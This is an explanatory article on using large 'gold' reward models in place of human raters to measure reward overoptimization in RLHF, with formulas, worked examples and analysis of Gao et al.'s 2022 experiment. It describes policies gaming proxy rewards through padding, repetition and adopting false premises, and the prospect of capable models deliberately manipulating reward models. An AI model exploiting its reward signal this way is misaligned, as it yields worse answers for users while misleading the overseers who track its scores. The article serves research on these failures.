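# Gold reward models as substitutes for human preference in studies of reward overoptimization

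## Reward models, overoptimization and why a model stands in for people

A gold reward model is a language model that gives texts a numerical score, which researchers treat as the truth about what people prefer for the purposes of an experiment. These experiments study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. RLHF uses an estimate of human preference because asking a person about every answer a model produces in training would be too expensive. The estimate has errors, and strong optimization exposes them. To measure the damage, researchers need to know what people would have preferred, but few laboratories can pay for enough human judgments. Since 2022, many researchers have used a gold model instead.

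### From comparisons to scores

People contribute to RLHF by comparing outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. Their published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. The task is simple because labelers only choose and never score quality, but the data are still noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers made the same choice as the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

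A reward model turns these choices into a score. The usual starting point is an existing language model with one extra output layer, which produces a single number r for a prompt and a response. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability P of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over those choices. Suppose A leads B by two points. The penalty is 0.13 if the labeler chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each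 other and may reverse their order.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the zero, which Stiennon and colleagues set at the average score of their human-written reference summaries. The reward model is also trained only on the kind of text that labelers compared. It can predict their choices well on that kind of text, and even somewhat beyond it. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training data, the larger of two reward models matched labelers' choices 66.5 percent of the time, while labelers matched each other 66.9 percent of the time. But those figures describe a fixed collection of summaries, and a reward model is used to change what the language model writes.

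### Optimizing a policy, and measuring how far

The policy is the language model whose answers developers want to improve. The simplest way to use a reward model on it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but takes n times as much computation for each answer. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. After many rounds, the policy produces high-scoring responses on the first draw.

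Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post, describes the special case where the new policy is equivalent to redrawing from the old one until a response lands in a chosen set. The KL distance is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under π₀, so restricting a policy to a set it would hit one time in a hundred gives a KL distance of about 4.6 nats.

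For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance between best-of-n sampling and the original policy can be computed from ranks alone. Each possible response has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's draws that score below it. A single draw is spread evenly over this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under this density the average of log u is −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n suits small amounts of optimization, and going much further requires reinforcement learning.

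Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and later papers commonly treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the best-of-n policy can at most return the better output every time, which is log 2 (0.69 nats) from the original model. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. That should usually hold for paragraph-length answers, but the formula can be far off for one-word answers.

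In reinforcement learning the distance has no such formula, and developers often restrain it with a KL penalty. The policy then maximizes

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers near those that the reward model saw in training. The exact solution of this problem is known. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, one extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as probable relative to its rivals; with β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

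KL distance from the starting policy measures optimization well within one method but poorly across methods, because the same distance represents different amounts of optimization in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. When Stiennon and colleagues matched a best-of-n policy and a PPO policy on average reward, labelers found their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had a larger KL distance.

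### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, from his course on RLHF, traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model that the policy trains against. It is called the proxy reward model, or proxy, because it stands in for an objective that nobody can compute.

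Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. Typically both rise at first, then true quality levels off and declines while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in 2020 when they had human labelers judge summaries from policies optimized to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and at the highest levels the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

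Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets higher proxy scores on new prompts as well as old ones, and the problem is what those scores measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, why this problem appears late. Early in training, high proxy scores go with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, where superficial features that tend to accompany quality dominate the score.

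Length is the best-documented of these correlates. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the average reward rose by 0.82. When they compared answers from before and after training within bins 20 tokens wide, the gain was only 0.02, so 98 percent of the improvement came from writing more. That figure is uncertain because few answers from the two models fell into the same bins, but in a second run with a stronger KL penalty, length still accounted for 85 percent of the gain. On a dataset of technical questions, it accounted for about half.

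Labelers often favour the fuller of two answers, and often they are right, so length predicts their choices and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues also favoured length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model gave the edited version the higher score in fewer than two thirds of cases, whereas human judges chose it in about three quarters. Once optimization has pushed answers well beyond the lengths that labelers compared, the training data no longer limit the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing optimized policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

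Singhal and colleagues could not fully settle whether those answers were better. The trained model beat its starting point in 58 percent of comparisons, but the judges were language models prompted to pick the better of two responses, and such judges may favour length themselves. A policy that the researchers rewarded only for length won 56 percent.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a newer kind of proxy, a language model that checks each answer against a written list of criteria. Training on medical questions made answers much longer and denser with claims, including false ones. Three leading models of 2026 compared the trained policy's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the criteria, but preferred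 the original on 78.4 percent without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Here the answers did become longer and worse, if the judges are right, though Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

### The price of a curve

To know when to stop optimizing, a developer needs the curve of true quality against KL distance, or at least enough of it to find the peak. With human raters, each point on that curve costs money because it is a different policy, and the comparisons made for the previous point concern answers that this policy no longer gives. Neighbouring points differ little, and the sampling error of a win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so telling two points apart can take a great many judgements.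 The finished curve describes only one proxy, so the raters have to start again to find out whether a larger proxy, or one with more training data, would peak later. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for their training set alone, and Gao and colleagues give this expense as the reason researchers had often observed overoptimization but never carefully measured it.

Studies of reward overoptimization can replace human raters with a large reward model, called the gold model, and define its score as the truth. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. After a policy is optimized against the proxy, the gold model scores the policy's outputs.

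A gold model saves sampling as well as labelers' wages. Once it has scored 1,000 sampled answers, a weighted average of those scores gives the expected result of best-of-n for every n up to 1,000, with no further sampling. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

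A gold model may imitate people imperfectly because it is itself a reward model, and the one in the original experiment was fitted to human comparisons in the same way as ordinary reward models. The experiment treated its scores as the true reward, so any errors it made about human preferences counted as correct. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

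Human raters do not entirely close that gap either. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called "noticeably more sycophantic", and began withdrawing it three days later. According to Lambert, users in the trial had preferred the new version, while a few expert testers felt that something was off. Still, a user trial at least records what some people chose. In a gold-model experiment, no person judges the optimized answers. The curve shows how far one reward model departs from another, and it is unclear how much that can tell us about people.

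## The first gold-model experiment, step by step

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that later gold-model studies copied or modified. They built it on InstructGPT, the company's project for training GPT-3 language models to follow written instructions. Their policies and reward models were all GPT-3 models of different sizes.

### Labels, proxies and a common scale

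The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that the InstructGPT team had already trained on human comparisons. The starting policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, had been trained for two passes on human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from this policy, scored both with the gold model, and recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held out 10 percent to test how well the proxies predicted labels outside their training data.

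Unlike human labels, these labels contain no noise. If the gold model scores one answer 0.2 points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first answer a 55 percent chance of winning a comparison, but under the experiment's rule it always wins. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random with these probabilities, but the results were noisier, so they kept the deterministic rule. Later studies added label noise to imitate human disagreement.

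The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model and the smallest was 1/2,000 its size. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than guessing.

Scores from different reward models don't have a common zero point or scale. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, a step they later thought unnecessary. They also had to correct the proxies' scores, because the exact labels recorded even a 55 percent preference as a certain win, which led the proxies to spread their scores too far apart. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that brought its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set. The proxy and gold scores can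 then be plotted on the same axis to show the gap between them.

This rescaling came after the experiments. It could not have affected the best-of-n results, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The researchers thought it probably made no difference to reinforcement learning either, since the training algorithm adjusts for the scale of its objective.

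They then optimized each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning they used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, except in the runs that tested the penalty. For best-of-n they went up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. OpenAI had reported earlier in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about the same KL divergence before true quality began to fall.

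The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the paper's appendix, illustrates the raw data. With n = 10 and a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000 the winner was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single question jump around, and a clean trend appears only in the average over many questions. But the gold model also scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", and few people would agree. One riddle proves little about the gold model's general accuracy, but it does show that such errors go straight into the results.

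### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance. For small changes to a policy, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like an ordinary distance. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

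Theory also supports using the square root. If a policy's response scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, any policy within KL distance K of it can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), which is linear in d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this limit in a simplified model of preference learning in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

The two fitted curves are

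best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gold score relative to the starting policy. The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method. In both formulas, a larger a means a faster gain and a larger b means that the gain erodes sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve is a·d − b·d², with slope a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

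d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b).

This curve is a parabola. It returns to the starting policy's score at d = a/b, which is twice the d of the peak and four times its KL distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d.

The second expression follows from putting log d = a/b − 1 back into the formula, since a − b(a/b − 1) is b.

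With a = 1 and b = 0.3, values invented for illustration, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 0.83 when d = 1.67. This is a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, which corresponds to n of about 43. The score falls to 0.66 at n = 1,000 and to 0.16, about a fifth of its peak, at n = 60,000. The same a and b in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at 106 nats, so coefficients from one method cannot be used for the other.

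A caption in the paper's appendix gives the wrong formula for the maximum best-of-n gold score. The figure plots the maximum that the formula predicts for proxies of different sizes, and the caption gives it as a/2b, which is the value of d at the peak. The maximum score is a²/4b. In the illustration, a/2b is 1.67 and a²/4b is 0.83. The 2023 conference version has the same caption. The plot may also contain the error, so it is safer to calculate the maximum from the coefficients.

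The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy. Its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, whereas the limit for normally distributed scores has a finite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and tried alternatives. The formula d(a − b·log(1 + d)) starts with a finite slope of a, but it extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(a − b·d^γ), requires a third constant, and the best fits gave it a small γ, which makes it almost the same as the logarithmic formula.

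Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to reduce the score afterward. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy's score may therefore be a fairer measure of optimization for comparing methods, since both methods directly increase it.

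### Which results were predictions

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula extrapolated well to the new data. Such advance predictions are rare in this literature. However, the test covered a modest range, since 10 nats is only about 30 percent further than 6 nats when measured in d, and it concerned the gold model's scores, not human preferences.

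The test was easier to pass for reinforcement learning because, as Gao and colleagues state in the conference version, they chose the form of this curve after seeing all the data. They fitted a and b to the shorter distances and compared the resulting curve with the longer ones. The fitted constants could still have given a poor match, but the researchers had already chosen a form that suited the longer distances.

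The researchers fitted the relation between the coefficients and proxy size to their data. They say it lets them predict the peak gold score for a given proxy, but they don't report testing this by leaving out a proxy size and predicting its result.

They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. It looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted badly, and extrapolated curves were too low at large KL distances. This matters because a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy's score, and would need to know how that score normally behaves to notice that something had gone wrong.

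Later work gives the shapes some support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits GPT-4 win rates for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

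### Proxy size, data and policy size

To study the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly following the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fit all proxy sizes, and only b changed. In both cases, b fell as the proxy grew.

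A lower b moves the peak further out and makes it higher. The effect is much stronger in the reinforcement learning formula because the peak's location depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, again as an illustration, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. The same change moves the best-of-n peak from 1 to 1.6 nats.

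The upper end of this trend is the most suspect. A 3-billion-parameter proxy is half the size of the gold model, has the same architecture, and was trained on the gold model's labels, so it may have scored well partly by becoming more like the gold model, including in its errors about what people prefer. Gao and colleagues added a warning to the conference version that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. If the proxy were identical to the gold model, the experiment would show no overoptimization, however badly both models misjudged what people prefer.

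More data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. To check whether the smaller data set had simply given the proxy too few training steps, the researchers made four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score after optimization did not change, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training.

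Larger proxies did not pass this threshold much earlier than smaller ones. The researchers said this contradicted some of their other internal findings and could be an artifact of the setup. They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their sizes and amounts of data, and found weak evidence for it. This rule would be useful if it held, because held-out loss is easy to measure.

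The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, though, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the square root. Under either formula, each additional comparison raises the peak score less than the one before.

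The experiment compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. It did not appear to exploit the proxy's weaknesses faster, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's and its proxy-gold gap was almost the same. Results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers hypothesized that if RLHF works by reweighting the answers that the starting policy would already give, a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human demonstrations. They cautioned that comparing two sizes could miss a trend.

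### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, also prevents overoptimization. They tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance, the penalty increased the proxy's score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Penalized runs settled at a shorter distance, and the researchers could have reached the same gold score by stopping an unpenalized run there.

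The penalty therefore widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the other runs did not use it. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty was helping.

Gao and colleagues warn in the paper that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. In replies to readers of their online summary, they said they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results. They had seen other settings that did not produce the effect, though it had also recurred in other environments. They based the comparison with early stopping on the overlap of the curves and had no data on whether a penalized policy resembles an early-stopped one. The proxy scores suggest that the two policies differ. They guessed that penalized runs, which take many more steps to reach the same distance, do something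 strange in the extra steps.

PPO complicates the result further because it limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the policy's movement away from the starting policy. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

Two later studies that also report gold scores suggest that the design of the penalty matters. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold score kept rising under a KL penalty only near the starting policy, while a method that kept the policy within the region covered by the proxy's training data avoided overoptimization at larger distances. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty that weakened during training did notably better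 than a fixed one, and periodically resetting the policy from which the penalty measures distance did better still. Both results are consistent with the 2022 finding about fixed penalties, but they make it unsafe to conclude that penalties in general amount to early stopping.

### Why the gold score falls

Noise alone would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score X plus an independent random error Z, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average gold score is

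x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is real and half is luck, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never stops rising. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart in a taxonomy of Goodhart effects that Gao and colleagues adopt. Since the measured gold scores did fall, there must have been some other effect, or the noise must have behaved differently from what this model assumes.

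Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range that the proxy saw in training, for instance by making them very long. On this reading, a reflects the loss to noise and b reflects the failures outside the training range. Since b falls as the proxy gets larger, larger proxies would then be more robust.

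*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) strengthens part of this argument. It proves that errors independent of true quality cannot cause overoptimization if they are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, and it reports that the reward models examined were light-tailed. The 2022 curves therefore probably arose because the proxy's errors depend on true quality. Answers with large errors in their favour tend to be bad, perhaps because the gold model penalizes the features that produce those errors, but the cause remains unclear. Assigning a and b to separate causes also seems too neat. A reader of the online summary raised this objection, and Gao and colleagues agreed that the boundaries are blurry, except for part of the regressional effect.

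They used the same interpretation to forecast what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh labels during optimization. Suppose that they split a total distance d into k equal rounds, that a and b stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. It would reduce the damage that b represents but not the loss to noise. The formula cannot hold for large k, because it implies unlimited improvement as rounds get shorter, a consequence of the infinite slope at the origin. Gao and colleagues note that k must have some maximum, and they did not run the retraining experiment.

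### The limits that the researchers stated

Gao and colleagues warned that results from their artificial setting might not transfer to real ones because reward models are substantially correlated. A proxy and a gold model of the same architecture may make the same mistakes, and outputs that exploit those mistakes would count as successes in the experiment. They had seen visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, but every experiment in the paper uses the InstructGPT environment.

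In their replies to readers, Gao and colleagues described three gaps between the proxy and human intent. The proxy is less reliable on answers unlike its training data, it captures that data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want, for instance when labelers choose an answer that only looks good. The experiment measures the combined effect of the first two, using the gold model's labels instead of human ones. Its main limitation is that the third gap cannot arise in this setup, and the researchers thought it plausible that most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective comes from that gap.

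Their other caution concerned the policies, which were GPT-3 models of at most 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues judged these models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the errors in the experiment arose from optimization without any intent to exploit the proxy. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so on purpose, and warned that their scaling laws could then break down.

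## What a gold score can and cannot measure

The gold model in the 2022 experiment both labelled the comparisons that trained the proxy and scored the policy after optimization. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used a 34-billion-parameter gold model only for scoring. Their main proxies were hand-written formulas that combined features such as an answer's length and its relevance to the question, so they needed no preference labels.

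What a study can show about human preference depends on whether people or models do each task in it. In some studies, the labels come from a simulated annotator, a prompted language model that chooses between responses in place of a person.

| Who labels the proxy's data | Who scores the policy | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | The same gold model | Gao and colleagues | How far the proxy departs from the gold model |
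| People | People | Stiennon and colleagues | How far the proxy departs from raters' choices |
| People | Language-model judge | Singhal and colleagues | How far the proxy departs from the judge |
| Simulated annotators | Language-model judge | A baseline of Kim and Seo | How far the annotators and the proxy together depart from the judge |

The first design treats the gold model's score as the truth, so the gold-human gap, the difference between that score and what people prefer, is zero by construction. If a gold model gave higher scores to answers with spelling mistakes, a proxy trained on its labels would learn to do the same, and optimizing against that proxy would add mistakes to the policy's answers. The gold score would rise, and the curves would show no sign of a problem.

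The other designs can expose bad labels if the labeller and the scorer make different mistakes. When people do both jobs, anything that misleads raters in general stays hidden, and there is evidence that raters are misled. The fourth design can turn into the first. One of Kim and Seo's baselines was UltraRM, a reward model trained on GPT-4's feedback and then on public datasets of human feedback. GPT-4 also judged the policies on the benchmarks, so any bias in its feedback could have counted as quality in the results.

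### Two gaps, one of them visible

Let P be the proxy's score for a response, G the gold score and H its value to people. The proxy's total error is then the sum of two gaps:

P − H = (P − G) + (G − H)

The first term is the proxy-gold gap and the second is the gold-human gap. A gold-model study measures only the first. The equation also assumes a common scale, but people don't supply one, so researchers would have to infer H from their choices, for instance with the Bradley–Terry formula. Several theoretical analyses of optimization against imperfect proxies skip this difficulty by assuming access to the true reward function, which, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out, may not be available in RLHF.

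The gap between proxy and gold scores can expose obvious failures. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), an over-optimized model was asked to name a company that gives back to its community, and it produced a paragraph that kept repeating "ensure compliance" and "ensure integrity". The proxy model scored this response 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The gold score is clearly more accurate, even without a human rating.

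Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used factual questions that suggested a wrong answer. Their proxies scored responses that adopted the wrong answer about the same as responses that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations. The average score from their two gold models was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that adopted the wrong answer. Because these questions have known answers, we can tell that the gold models were right about quality here and did not merely disagree with the proxies.

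A gold model can score responses higher or lower than people would. If it underrates something that people like and the proxy rewards, the gap between proxy and gold scores overstates overoptimization. If the proxy has learned the gold model's mistakes, the gap probably understates overoptimization, because optimization then selects responses that both models overrate.

### A worked example

Suppose that three independent quantities vary among the starting policy's responses, all normally distributed with an average of zero. Human value H has variance 1. The gold model has an error S with variance 0.25, and the proxy has learned this error from the gold model's labels, so S is a shared error. The proxy also has an error E of its own, with variance 0.5. Then

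G = H + S, with variance 1.25

P = H + S + E, with variance 1.75

The proxy's standard deviation is 1.32, so responses two standard deviations above average have a proxy score of 2.65. With independent normal quantities, each component contributes to that score in proportion to its variance. Human value contributes 1.51, the shared error 0.38 and the proxy's own error 0.76. The gold score includes the first two, so it rises by 1.51 + 0.38 = 1.89.

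A gold-model study would report that 0.76 of the 2.65 points, or 29 percent, were false. Measured against human preference, 43 percent were false, because the 0.38 points gained from the shared error are false too.

If more training removed the proxy's own error completely, the proxy and the gold model would be identical, and selecting outputs two standard deviations above the mean would give a score of 2.24 on both. The measured shortfall would be zero, but the real gain for people would be only 1.79, so a fifth of the apparent improvement would still be false. More gold-labelled data cannot reduce that fifth, and the gold score cannot be used to detect it.

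Wang, Du and colleagues call the measured shortfall the capture index, which is one minus the gain in gold score divided by the gain in proxy score. An index of 0 means that the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 means that it did not change, and anything above 1 means that it fell. In the example the index is 0.29, but this number depends on the units. Wang, Du and colleagues divide each model's scores by that model's standard deviation, which gives 0.15 for the gold model and 0.24 for people. The gold model's index is lower than people's on both scales, but indices from studies with different scaling are not comparable.

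Wang, Du and colleagues also ran a test that shows why a gold-based measure becomes less trustworthy once the gold model is used in training. During reinforcement learning, they audited a random share of the policy's answers. Each audited answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They no longer considered the gold score neutral in these runs, so they relied on judges from an unrelated model family. With heavy fines on 2 percent of answers, the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20. The trained policy won 67.2 percent of comparisons with the starting policy, up from 66.6 percent without audits. The index may have halved partly because the fines held down the proxy score, but anyone reading it alone would have expected much better answers.

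### When the gold score rises and human preference falls

In the Gaussian example people always gain something, only less than the gold score suggests. A shared error can also reverse the direction. Let x be how much longer an answer is than the starting policy's average, in hundreds of words, and suppose that length is all that varies. The gold model rewards length without limit, while people like it only up to a point:

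G = x

H = x − x²/4

Human preference, H, peaks at 1 when x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 4 and −1.25 at x = 5. If the proxy has learned the gold model's rule exactly, the proxy-gold gap is zero at every length. The experiment would then show steady improvement and no overoptimization, even at lengths where people prefer the original answers.

Ordinary validation would not catch this. Both functions rise up to x = 2, so the gold model ranks every pair of answers in that range as people do. If the human comparisons used to test it include only answers up to that length, its accuracy is 100 percent. When both answers are beyond x = 2, it always gives the higher score to the one that people like less.

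Real gold models do better on length than this invented one. When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. In the experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, the shorter response won 55.6 percent of the pairs that the gold models labelled. The example shows the kind of error to worry about, but in practice the feature would have to be one that the gold model fails to penalize.

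A gold score may not measure sameness across a policy's outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and judged them with a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which reads two stories for the same prompt and picks the better one. In one of their settings, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage opened with the same line. The gold model cannot detect this repetition because it compares only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, but a person who read ten of the stories would notice it.

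In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model rated policies trained with proxies that give a verdict without reasoning higher than policies trained with proxies that reason first. They did not claim that this ranking held for human readers. In a limited check, a larger language model from the same family preferred stories from the first group of policies in 42 of 80 comparisons. With so few comparisons, a result this close to even neither confirms nor refutes the ranking.

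### When the gold model's errors cancel

The gold score measures the average change in human value correctly when its error is unrelated to anything in the proxy. Suppose the proxy learned from people and has only its own error, so P = H + E, while the gold model has a separate error S. With the same variances as before, selecting responses two standard deviations above the proxy's mean raises the proxy score by 2.45 and human value by an average of 1.63. The average gold score also rises by 1.63, because selecting on the proxy favours neither positive nor negative values of S. The gold model is still wrong about individual responses, but the curve is right on average, and scoring more prompts makes it more precise.

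This requires that the proxy has not learned S. Using the gold model to label the proxy's training data makes that less likely, since training rewards the proxy for reproducing every regularity in the labels, including the mistaken ones. The gold model's errors could still cancel if they were too erratic for the proxy to learn. It would be safer to train the proxy on human labels and use the gold model only for scoring, ideally with pretraining and raters that differ from the proxy's. Even then, the two may share errors, since measured correlations between reward models are substantial.

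Even if a gold model's errors average zero, its score can also rise without limit while the average true value of the selected answers stays bounded. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example about proxies that applies equally to a gold model whose errors the proxy shares. True value is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is zero for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and normally distributed with variance 4 for the middling answers. The error therefore averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest total scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, because very good answers are rare and have no error to raise their scores. The footnote gives the limit of the average true value as 0, which looks like a mistake. Under its assumptions the limit is 1, since the best of the middling answers need the smallest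 errors to reach a high score.

### The gold model outside its own training data

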